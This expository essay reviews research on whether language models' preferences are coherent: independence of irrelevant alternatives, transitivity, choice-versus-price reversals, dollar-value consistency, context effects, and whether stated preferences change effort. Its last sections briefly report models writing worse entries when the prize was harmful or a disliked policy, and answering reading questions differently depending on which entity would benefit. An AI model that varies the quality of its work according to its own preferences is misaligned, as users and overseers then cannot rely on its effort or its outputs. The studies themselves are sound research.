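Suppose a diner chooses soup when the menu offers soup or salad. If the waiter adds that there is also fish, she may switch to the fish, but it would be odd to switch to the salad. Amartya Sen's property alpha rules out the switch to salad, because it requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. If she chose salad from the three dishes, she should also have chosen it when the only options were soup and salad.

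Duncan Luce's condition requires the ratio of choice probabilities, P(soup)/P(salad), to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Both conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but they are far from equivalent.

| Menu | Soup | Salad | Fish | Soup : salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and salad | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 |
| All three, both conditions hold | 54% | 36% | 10% | 1.5 |
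| All three, only Luce's condition fails | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| All three, both fail | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |

(The table applies alpha to the dish she chooses most often.)

Luce's condition is much less plausible as a requirement of rationality. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. If he doesn't care about the colour, he should still drive half the time. Under Luce's condition, driving and taking the red bus must remain equally likely. Since the blue bus is as attractive as the red one, he would then drive only a third of the time.

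Alpha has exceptions too, because a menu can carry information. In an example from Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, which he takes as a sign of a good chef.

### Portfolios with a third option

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests whether the same 12 models satisfy Luce's condition and transitivity. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to reply with a single letter.

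To test transitivity, the researchers compared three portfolios in pairs, in both orders, and corrected for position. They scored a triple only if its first two comparisons formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so random choices would score about 0.5. The paper's text reports scores from 0.957 to 1.000, which matches its table for 11 of the 12 models, but the table lists 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

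The test for added options used a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. If adding it multiplies or divides the odds between the original two by a factor f, the score is 2/(1 + f). A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third. In another test, the researchers offered the same portfolio under both letters. A model scored 1 if it chose each letter equally often and 0 if it always chose the same one.

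The table gives the results for the seven open-weight models. Decisiveness is the researchers' estimate of how strongly a difference in utility affects a model's log-odds.

| Model | Decisiveness | Transitivity | Added option | Identical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.269 |
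| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.797 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |

The researchers conclude that independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom the models satisfy least well. But the transitivity score depends only on which portfolio the model chooses more often in each pair, whereas the independence score falls if adding an option changes the odds of choosing one portfolio over another at all. A model that chose A three times as often as B, and then nine times as often once another portfolio was added, would score 0.5 on independence even though it still preferred A. Counting how often the added portfolio changed which of the two the model preferred would allow a fairer comparison with transitivity.

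The score also tends to penalise decisive models. Among the open models, scores fell as decisiveness rose, except that Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B swap places. A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to rank portfolios the same way but with different degrees of decisiveness. The least decisive copy scored 0.948 for an added option and one four times as decisive scored 0.496, while both were perfectly transitive. Decisiveness can't fully explain the scores, since Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was very decisive and still scored 0.802.

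Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 when the options were identical, meaning they chose the same letter more than 95% of the time. This is not a problem in itself, because both letters stand for the same portfolio and the model has to pick one. Position matters more when the portfolios differ. Among the open models, it decided none of the comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 14% of those in which the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that should have been about equally attractive to the model.

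A third of the comparisons in the transitivity test were of the first, easy kind, which helps to explain the high scores. Rephrasing the question without changing the portfolios lowered Gemma 2's transitivity score from 0.986 to 0.890.

### Why transitivity fares best

The contrast is sharper when models recommend films. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on scenarios built from MovieLens-100K, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases and property alpha in 37–65%. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers eight other models, also found coherent pairwise choices between films.

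Much of the gap could come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model ranks three films A, B, C from best to worst, but makes an error in 15% of its answers. When it chooses between two films, an error means naming the worse one. When it chooses from all three, an error means naming B or C, with equal probability. Its pairwise answers will form a cycle about 13% of the time. It will violate alpha about 37% of the time, because the film it chooses from all three will lose to at least one of the others in a pairwise choice. These figures match the top of Upadhyay's range for transitivity and the bottom of the range for alpha, even though the model has a single ranking and a constant error rate.

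The difference arises because most single errors don't create a cycle. If the model wrongly prefers B to A, its answers form the ranking BAC, and if it wrongly prefers C to B, they form ACB. Only an error about A and C produces a cycle, and that is usually the easiest pair to get right. Alpha is harder to satisfy because the film chosen from all three has to win both of its pairwise comparisons. A model that answered at random would pass the transitivity test 75% of the time but the alpha test only 25% of the time.

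Alpha is also stronger than transitivity of pairwise choices. If pairwise choices form a cycle, any film chosen from all three must lose to one of the others, so every cycle implies a violation of alpha. But alpha can also fail without a cycle, because transitive pairwise choices don't determine what is chosen from larger menus. If a chooser picks one option from every possible menu, alpha holds throughout only if a single ranking explains all the choices.

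However, an error rate of 15% can't explain alpha violations as high as 65%. A transitivity test uses the same kind of question three times, but an alpha test changes the number of options, which may change how position affects the answer. A longer list of films might also suggest something about the viewer's taste, in which case switching recommendations could be sensible. Shuffling the films and stating the viewer's taste in full would help separate these explanations.

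Neither pattern holds for every model and task. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that earlier models did poorly on both transitivity and added options. By contrast, *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the software package prefgraph, describes a test in which GPT-4o mini chose workplace actions from 15 overlapping menus. At temperature 0, its choices contained no cycles in 92% of the configurations for sorting alerts and 74% of those for the least consistent task. In that task, adding a third action often reversed its choice between the other two.

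## Choosing, pricing and exchanging the same items

A researcher can also keep the options the same and change the question. If she asks someone which of two gambles he would rather play, and later asks what each is worth to him, he should put the higher price on the one he chose. This follows from procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. An experiment that uses only forced choices can't test it, however many pairs it covers.

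### People who choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of gambles with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose from six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

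| | Higher price on the safer gamble | Higher price on the riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier gamble | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer gamble about half the time, but in five out of six of those cases they priced the riskier one higher. They rarely chose the riskier gamble and priced the safer one higher.

Careless answers can't explain this pattern. If a share p of the true preferences favour the safer gamble, and people make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing, the four percentages imply a value for p(1 − p). Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated values between 0.27 and 0.32 for their three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

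The reversals also persisted in the third experiment, in which 14 students answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the gambles for money. They made the expected reversal in 32.1% of cases and the opposite one in 4.8%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Selling prices in the first experiment averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier gambles and 7 cents below it for the safer ones. People choosing between two gambles have no such starting point. One student explained that his valuation had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

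Economists were sceptical of preference reversals. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted.

### Telling a cycle from a change of method

A preference reversal can look like a violation of transitivity without being one. Suppose a student chooses the safer of two gambles but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $6. Her answers seem to form a cycle, because she prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, the riskier one is worth $6 to her, she prefers $6 to $3.50, and $3.50 is what the safer gamble is worth to her. But this cycle combines one choice with two prices. If choosing and pricing don't measure the same preferences, there may be no cycle in her choices or her prices alone.

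In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by also having people choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. When the sum lies between the two prices, as $5 does here, these choices show which explanation applies.

| Safer gamble or $5 | Riskier gamble or $5 | What it shows | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Riskier gamble | Her choices form a cycle | 10.0% |
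| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the riskier gamble | 65.5% |
| Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | She underpriced the safer gamble | 6.1% |
| Safer gamble | $5 | She did both | 18.4% |

In the first row, she chooses the riskier gamble over $5, $5 over the safer gamble, and the safer gamble over the riskier one. In the other three, her choices are transitive and at least one of her prices contradicts them. Nine in ten reversals were therefore failures of procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the riskier gamble. Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that a prize in dollars counts for more when the answer must also be in dollars.

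A later experiment with delayed payments found about as many reversals but substantial intransitivity in people's choices, and the paper reporting it disputes the 1990 account of the causes. Random errors might also matter more than the simple calculation above allows. A gamble can hardly be worth more than its top prize, so a careless price can be too high by much more when that prize is $16 than when it is $4. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) warns that simply comparing choice proportions may be the wrong test of whether two procedures agree. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduced the reversals with both lotteries and delayed payments, and found them inconsistent with noise-based theories in which the majority choice must match the option with the higher median valuation.

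A list of prices can't violate transitivity, because prices are numbers and can't form a cycle. A chooser's choices could also be transitive, yet rank the same gambles differently from its prices.

### The same test with four language models

A preregistered experiment published online in 2026 looked for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Each model was tested on every pair in three prompt formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. For each combination, the author asked ten times which gamble the model preferred and ten times for the selling price of each gamble, making 25,920 separate requests in total.

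Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the probability that a price drawn from the safer gamble's ten exceeds one drawn from the riskier gamble's ten, with ties counting half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term is the usual human reversal and the second is its opposite. A model that chose the safer gamble 90% of the time but priced it higher only 30% of the time would score 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Since the choices and prices came from separate requests, the author also calculated the lowest rate that any pairing of the answers could give, which is the difference between c and v (0.6 in this example).

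| Main prompt format, average of four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lowest possible rate | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The 48.4% rate does not mean much alone, because random answers would give about 50%. But random answers would also produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, and here the human kind was more than four times as common. The low inconsistency on the control pairs also suggests that the models could compare gambles well enough when probability and prize did not conflict.

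The treatment of ties makes the result less certain. Suppose a model prices every gamble at its expected value and, when two values are equal, always chooses the safer gamble. It is indifferent between the two, so its choice doesn't contradict its prices. Yet for such a pair c is 1 and v is 0.5, and the formula gives an inconsistency rate of 50%, all of it in the human direction. The author also counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, which adds to the problem. Only some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected values, but ties could still account for a good part of the measured rate. Separate figures for strict price reversals would show how much.

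The author suggests three possible causes of the reversals, which the experiment can't distinguish: the models may give prizes more weight when pricing, switch between different ways of answering, or have learned the pattern from published examples. The author also can't attribute the improvement to reasoning alone, because a provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once. Replies at the highest setting were about ten times as long on average, although Gemini's visible replies got no longer. The human studies found reversals within one person's answers, but each request here started a new conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within a single conversation.

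If the pattern is real, a utility function fitted to a model's choices would describe those choices but often fail to predict the prices the model gives. Anyone claiming that the model has that utility function would then need to specify which kind of question it applies to.

### One dollar value for each item

An AI system's choices and prices can rank options in the same order but imply different amounts by which one option is better than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) uses flights, apartments and hotel rooms to test for cardinal consistency, which requires the sizes of these differences to match as well as the order.

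Each prompt described a user, for instance someone who wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight, and the model estimated what that user would pay rather than stating its own preferences. Inconsistent answers would therefore be evidence that the model lacks a single stable estimate of the user's preferences, or can't express it in every format. They wouldn't show that the model's own preferences are incoherent. Consistency matters to developers because some systems fit a utility function to such estimates and then choose on the user's behalf.

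Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question. In price questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In exchange questions, they presented two offers, such as item x at price p and item y at price q, and asked how much the price of y would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two. A positive answer means y could cost more, and a negative answer means it would have to cost less.

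The hypothesis is that every item has one dollar value U that reproduces the average answers to both kinds of question. The average answer to a price question about x should be U(x), and the average answer to the exchange question should be

(U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p).

The values can be anything at all, so the hypothesis doesn't require the user to value, say, each extra hour of travel equally. Ford and colleagues find the values that fit best and measure the remaining error by

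T = √( average over all questions of (average answer − predicted answer)² ).

Two further checks locate the disagreement without fitting any values. The chain check compares a direct exchange from one offer to another with the sum of the exchanges through a third offer. The price check compares an exchange with the difference between two price answers, after adjusting for the listed prices.

Answers can fail both checks while ranking everything consistently. In an invented example, three flights, A, B and C, have the same listed price.

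| Question | Average answer | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Most the user would pay for A | $300 | $291.25 |
| Most the user would pay for B | $310 | $311.25 |
| Most the user would pay for C | $315 | $322.50 |
| Extra that B could cost, compared with A | $40 | $20.00 |
| Extra that C could cost, compared with B | $30 | $11.25 |
| Extra that C could cost, compared with A | $20 | $31.25 |

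All six answers fit the ranking C, B, A, so they pass a test of transitivity. But the dollar amounts are inconsistent. If B is worth $40 more than A and C is worth $30 more than B, C must be worth $70 more than A, yet the direct answer puts that difference at $20. No set of dollar values can satisfy all three exchanges. The prices also conflict with the exchanges, because B's price is only $10 higher than A's instead of $40. The best-fitting values leave an error of T ≈ $13.

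A transitive ranking is no evidence that the distances between options are meaningful. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't support results that depend on those distances, such as the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculated from fitted utilities.

### How far the answers were from any set of values

Ford and colleagues tested six models in July 2026. They asked each model 300 questions in separate conversations, repeating every question 15 times. The questions covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each domain. The table gives the average error T in dollars and as a share of the average listed price, followed by the share of comparisons that failed each check at the 5% level.

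| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Failed chain check | Failed price check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 39.6% | 64.6% |
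| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 6.2% | 41.7% |

The price check failed more often than the chain check for every model, and its disagreements were generally larger. The models were more consistent within one kind of question than between the two kinds, as people are with choices and prices. Most disagreements were about amounts, but in 2.1–12.5% of each model's comparisons, the price and exchange answers clearly favoured different offers. In those cases, a system choosing for the user would have picked a different offer depending on which kind of question was used.

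The errors were generally larger than chance variation would produce. Ford and colleagues simulated answers that varied as much as the real ones but whose true averages fitted a single set of values. They did this separately for each user description and corrected for running nine tests per model. Five models' errors were significantly larger than the simulated ones in all nine tests, and Qwen's were significantly larger in four.

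The size of an error is a poor guide to how inconsistent a model is, because T also includes chance variation. Qwen's average error for apartments was larger than Claude's, yet none of Qwen's three apartment tests was significant and all of Claude's were. Qwen's low failure rates on the two checks are ambiguous for the same reason, since its answers varied enough to hide disagreements that would have been significant in a model with less variable answers.

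The high error figures for hotels also need to be interpreted carefully. Three values had to account for 23 average answers about hotels, while 19 values had to account for 38 about flights, which left more room to absorb disagreements among the flight answers. If the disagreements were random and equally large, this difference would make the hotel error only about a third larger than the flight error, but as a share of price it was about four to nine times as large. The choice of rooms and prices may explain more of the gap. Rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and listed prices from $100 to $1,000, and a model may have no sensible answer for a half-star room at $1,000.

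Small errors can also accumulate along a chain. In a supplementary test, Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into more and more steps. The average disagreement between a model's direct value for the whole change and the sum of its values for the steps grew as steps were added. Between two steps and 16, it rose from 5.8% to 11.6% of the price for GPT-5.5 and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. Rounding could cause this. A model that rounds every $2 difference up to $5 would value 16 steps at $80 instead of $32. Four chains are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results suggest that adding up a model's judgments of small differences is an unreliable way to value a large one.

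### What the dollar scale assumes

The hypothesis assumes that an offer's utility equals the item's value minus its price, so an extra dollar matters equally whether the user is already paying $100 or $1,000. Economists call this assumption quasi-linearity in money, and the axioms of rational choice don't require it.

A consistent user with a limited budget can fail the price check, and one of the apartment descriptions mentions staying within "a reasonable rental budget". Suppose a traveller has $400 and values a good hotel room at $500 and a plain one at $250. With both listed at $100, she would accept a price increase of up to $250 for the good room, because $350 is within her budget. But the most she can pay for the good room is $400, only $150 more than her maximum for the plain one. Her answers fail the price check by $100, although she has a complete and transitive ranking of everything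 she can afford. The chain check also depends on quasi-linearity, because each exchange starts from a different listed price.

Some failures may therefore reflect sensible assumptions about the user's budget, and others may come from how a model interprets the price question. Ford and colleagues take "the maximum price they would pay" to mean the price at which the user would be indifferent between buying and not buying. The prompt does not state this, so a model could reasonably answer with the most a user would pay when similar flights are on sale elsewhere. The results are good evidence against a single quasi-linear dollar value for each item, but weaker evidence against the existence of any utility function, because one that allowed for budgets might fit more of the answers.

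Ford and colleagues recommend asking people the same questions, since human valuations also depend on how researchers ask for them. That comparison would show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they estimate. A developer could instead infer prices from choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between hotel rooms at different prices, then used a statistical model of the choices to estimate how much each feature is worth. Larger models' choices mostly produced economically coherent values, but paraphrasing the questions changed the estimates considerably.

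## Whether stated preferences carry over to other contexts and to action

A model can satisfy transitivity in two settings and still rank the options differently in each. Suppose it ranks three policies in the order A, B, C while drafting a news article and C, B, A while drafting a school essay. Both rankings are transitive and each fits a utility function, but a researcher who used the first to predict the second would get every pairwise choice wrong. Whether preferences carry over between settings therefore has to be tested separately.

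Many researchers who study this question use "revealed preference" loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the principles a model states in reply to general questions with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios, and calls the decisions revealed preferences. Those decisions usually have no real consequences, so in the stricter sense they are stated preferences too. Whether a model's stated principles match its decisions in scenarios is also a separate question from whether its preferences affect the work it does, and the two can have different answers.

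### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Earlier robustness checks mostly changed a prompt's wording, punctuation or option order. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task the model was doing when it chose. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or it had no task beyond answering. In every case, it could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

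In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were objective, democracy and life expectancy. With 105 pairs, both presentation orders and 20 repetitions, each model answered 126,000 prompts. Each of 300 tests then compared a model's choices on one trait between two contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests, where chance would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the group, was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least.

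All five models ranked the Global North (the richer industrialised countries) higher under a neutral prompt, which set no task, than they did on average across contexts, and ranked the Global South higher when writing a vlog. An audit that uses only neutral prompts would therefore overstate how much these models favour rich countries in other kinds of writing.

In the second experiment, models compared 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues had used. The broad order of categories stayed the same across contexts, but rankings within a category often changed, and exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The broad order can hold while exchange rates shift this much because, when the fitted utility curve is shallow, small changes in a model's choices have a large effect on the rates. If the square root in Thurstone's formula is 1 and the slope is 0.1, a factor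 of 2.47 requires a change in utility of only 0.09, enough to move an even choice to 54%. With a slope of 0.5, it requires a change of 0.45, enough to move an even choice to 67%.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences belong to a model in a particular context. One objection is that the model may only be writing what suits the genre, as a novelist does when she gives a character opinions she doesn't share. The researchers chose tasks over assigned roles to avoid this problem. Their prompts never tell the model to be someone else, though the vlog task comes close because the script has to speak in the user's voice. The objection also applies to the neutral prompt, since the conventions of a survey question could also shape the answer, and there is no obvious reason to treat that answer as the model's own view.

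A defender of one stable ranking could instead include the context in the description of each option, as Broome does with apparent violations of transitivity. "Praising Kenya in a vlog" and "praising Kenya in a news article" would then be different options, and a preference reversal between the two contexts would not contradict the ranking. But the utility function would be less useful, because one fitted to choices about news articles would no longer predict choices about vlogs, which would involve options that were never tested.

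### When a model may decline to choose

Forced choices can create a gap between abstract and contextual preferences by making a model answer when it has no view. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) says that forced choices generalise poorly because the answers depend heavily on framing and on the constraints of the task. As evidence, it cites *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a study of the unreliability of evaluations of models' cultural alignment. Mahajan and colleagues then measured how much of the gap came from forcing the model to choose.

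They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They also had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, each of which set some of these values against others. The two tasks produced two rankings of the values for each model. In the expanded version of each task, a model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
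|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Expanded | Forced | Much higher, e.g. from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding these answers from the ranking made it agree much better with the forced choices in the dilemmas, probably because a forced answer is close to arbitrary when the model has no firm view, and so adds noise. Under this protocol, more capable models also showed better agreement (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but the other two protocols showed no such relationship. A claim that values become more coherent with capability can therefore depend on whether the prompt allowed a neutral answer.

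The collapse in the last row is harder to interpret. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and linking all the values in one ranking takes at least 15 decisive comparisons, so a model that answers neutrally on more than 87.5% of the abstract pairs can't have a complete ranking. If it also gives few decisive answers in the dilemmas, a correlation near zero may only mean that there were too few to correlate, so it doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

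Neutral answers also bear on completeness. "Equal Preference" is compatible with it, but "Depends" might express a preferential gap. A model could also answer "Depends" because the question is too general, even if it has a definite preference in every particular case. Many people would say "Depends" if asked to choose between truthfulness and privacy. This explanation is less convincing when models said "Depends" about a dilemma described in detail, although even a detailed dilemma can leave out facts that matter.

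Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own abstract ranking as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. A few models moved closer to their stated values, but many moved further away, including all the Claude models. A model can thus produce a ranking in answer to one set of questions and fail to apply it to another, even when the ranking is in its instructions.

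### Rating, choosing and writing

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to the same situations across three tasks. It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections and 35 configurations of open-weight models, including 15 that used base models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any of them. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and wrote mainly about legal options and safety.

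Ratings generally predicted choices. In the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the model chose the response it had rated higher a median of about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half a success. In ten of the 17, the effect also passed the researchers' checks for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across the four collections. The other 18 configurations lacked enough usable answers, so the finding does not cover them.

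The 73% probably understates the agreement. The rating scale had only six steps, so two responses could easily tie. If half the pairs were tied, even a perfectly consistent model would score only 75%.

To compare these answers with free writing, Chetvergov and colleagues converted them all into profiles over psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as security and achievement. The rank correlation between profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The lower figures could mean that models express different values when they write freely, or that the programs scoring the text are inaccurate. The main scoring method found no values in 47% of the free answers, while the four alternatives found some in about 97%. Given this disagreement, the researchers decline to claim that any configuration has the same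 profile in ratings and free text. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) also reports weak correlations between the values that five older models expressed in short reactions and in long answers. The correlation between two long formats was similarly weak, so the difference between choosing and writing can't be the whole explanation.

In the last step, each model chose between its own free answer and the prepared responses, with each pair shown in both orders. A comparison scored +1 if the model picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the prepared one both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A model would get this score if, for example, it picked its own answer both times in 85% of comparisons, picked the prepared one both times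 in 6%, and switched in 9%. This preference is strong and stable, but it may have little to do with values. The model's own answer is in its own style and could cover more of the situation than a prepared response. Models often preferred their own answer even when its value profile differed from the one in their ratings.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People usually make an effort to get what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between outcomes in four domains. Three domains involved saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. They then fitted a Thurstonian utility function to each model's choices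 in each domain.

These preferences were very consistent by the usual standards. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain. Saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

The models then entered writing competitions with essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on the causes of an incident, and translations from Chinese. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

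A null result would mean little if the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing or the judges couldn't detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons, in which they urged the model to try as hard as possible, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or promised that the sponsor would fund something harmful.

| First entry | Second entry | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
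|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to try hard | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work, whereas urging them to try hard improved it in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Urging also lengthened the incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. Letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't change the result.

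The overall null result is fairly precise. The judges tied on 54% of the 8,400 pairs, which the table excludes. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the preferred outcome's advantage shrinks to about half a percentage point, and the upper end of the interval falls below two points. The results for single models are much less precise. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant effect, but assuming ties were spread evenly, a combination would have needed a win rate of about 64% to reach significance after correction for multiple tests. The tests could therefore have missed a modest tendency in one model to work harder for outcomes it prefers.

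### Objections to the null result

The models were not already doing their best, since the appeal to effort improved their entries. They also wrote no better for the most valued outcomes, such as saving 1,000 lives, than when the prompt named no outcome. These results answer the objection that an agent with a strong preference might still write equally good essays for either outcome. If effort were no burden to the agent, it might do its best even to save one cockroach, because that is still better than saving nothing. The results also answer a commenter in an online discussion of the study who suggested that the models' writing might already be as good as it could get.

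Another commenter thought the models could probably tell that the scenario was made up. No sponsor existed, just as nobody could carry out the threats of shutdown and deletion that Mikaelson and colleagues had used. A model that didn't believe in the prize would have no reason to work for it, whatever its preferences. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same competition prompts did change the quality of the writing, and that when the models reasoned, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the competition at face value.

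The first answer is weaker than it looks because developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, and this training could affect a model's writing whether or not it takes the scenario to be real. For example, a model can refuse to help with a bioweapon even in a story. The second answer is more direct evidence, but it comes from runs with reasoning, and most of the experiment was run without it. A promise that the researchers kept, such as one to make a small donation, would be a better test, though the model would still have to believe it.

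Zhou and Ackerman did not fit utilities to the harmful outcomes, which they chose because developers had probably trained the models against them. But a model would surely rank "fund bioweapons" near the bottom, and its entries were worse when that was the prize. Models may also have written worse entries for ordinary policies they disliked. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, which Ackerman attributed to worse writing for disliked policies rather than better writing for liked ones. The evidence is therefore strong that attractive outcomes didn't raise quality, but weaker that a model's preferences never affect its work.

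Zhou and Ackerman infer that the choice tests don't detect the kind of desires that motivate people and animals, and that alarming preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for how well AI systems write when promised a reward, but other kinds of behaviour follow stated preferences much more closely.

### Advice, estimates and the choice of tasks

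*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities that could receive donations. It then examined what the models did in separate conversations when a user's request involved those entities.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation with stated preference |
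|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to advise on an entity | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the entity would benefit | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relationship in two |

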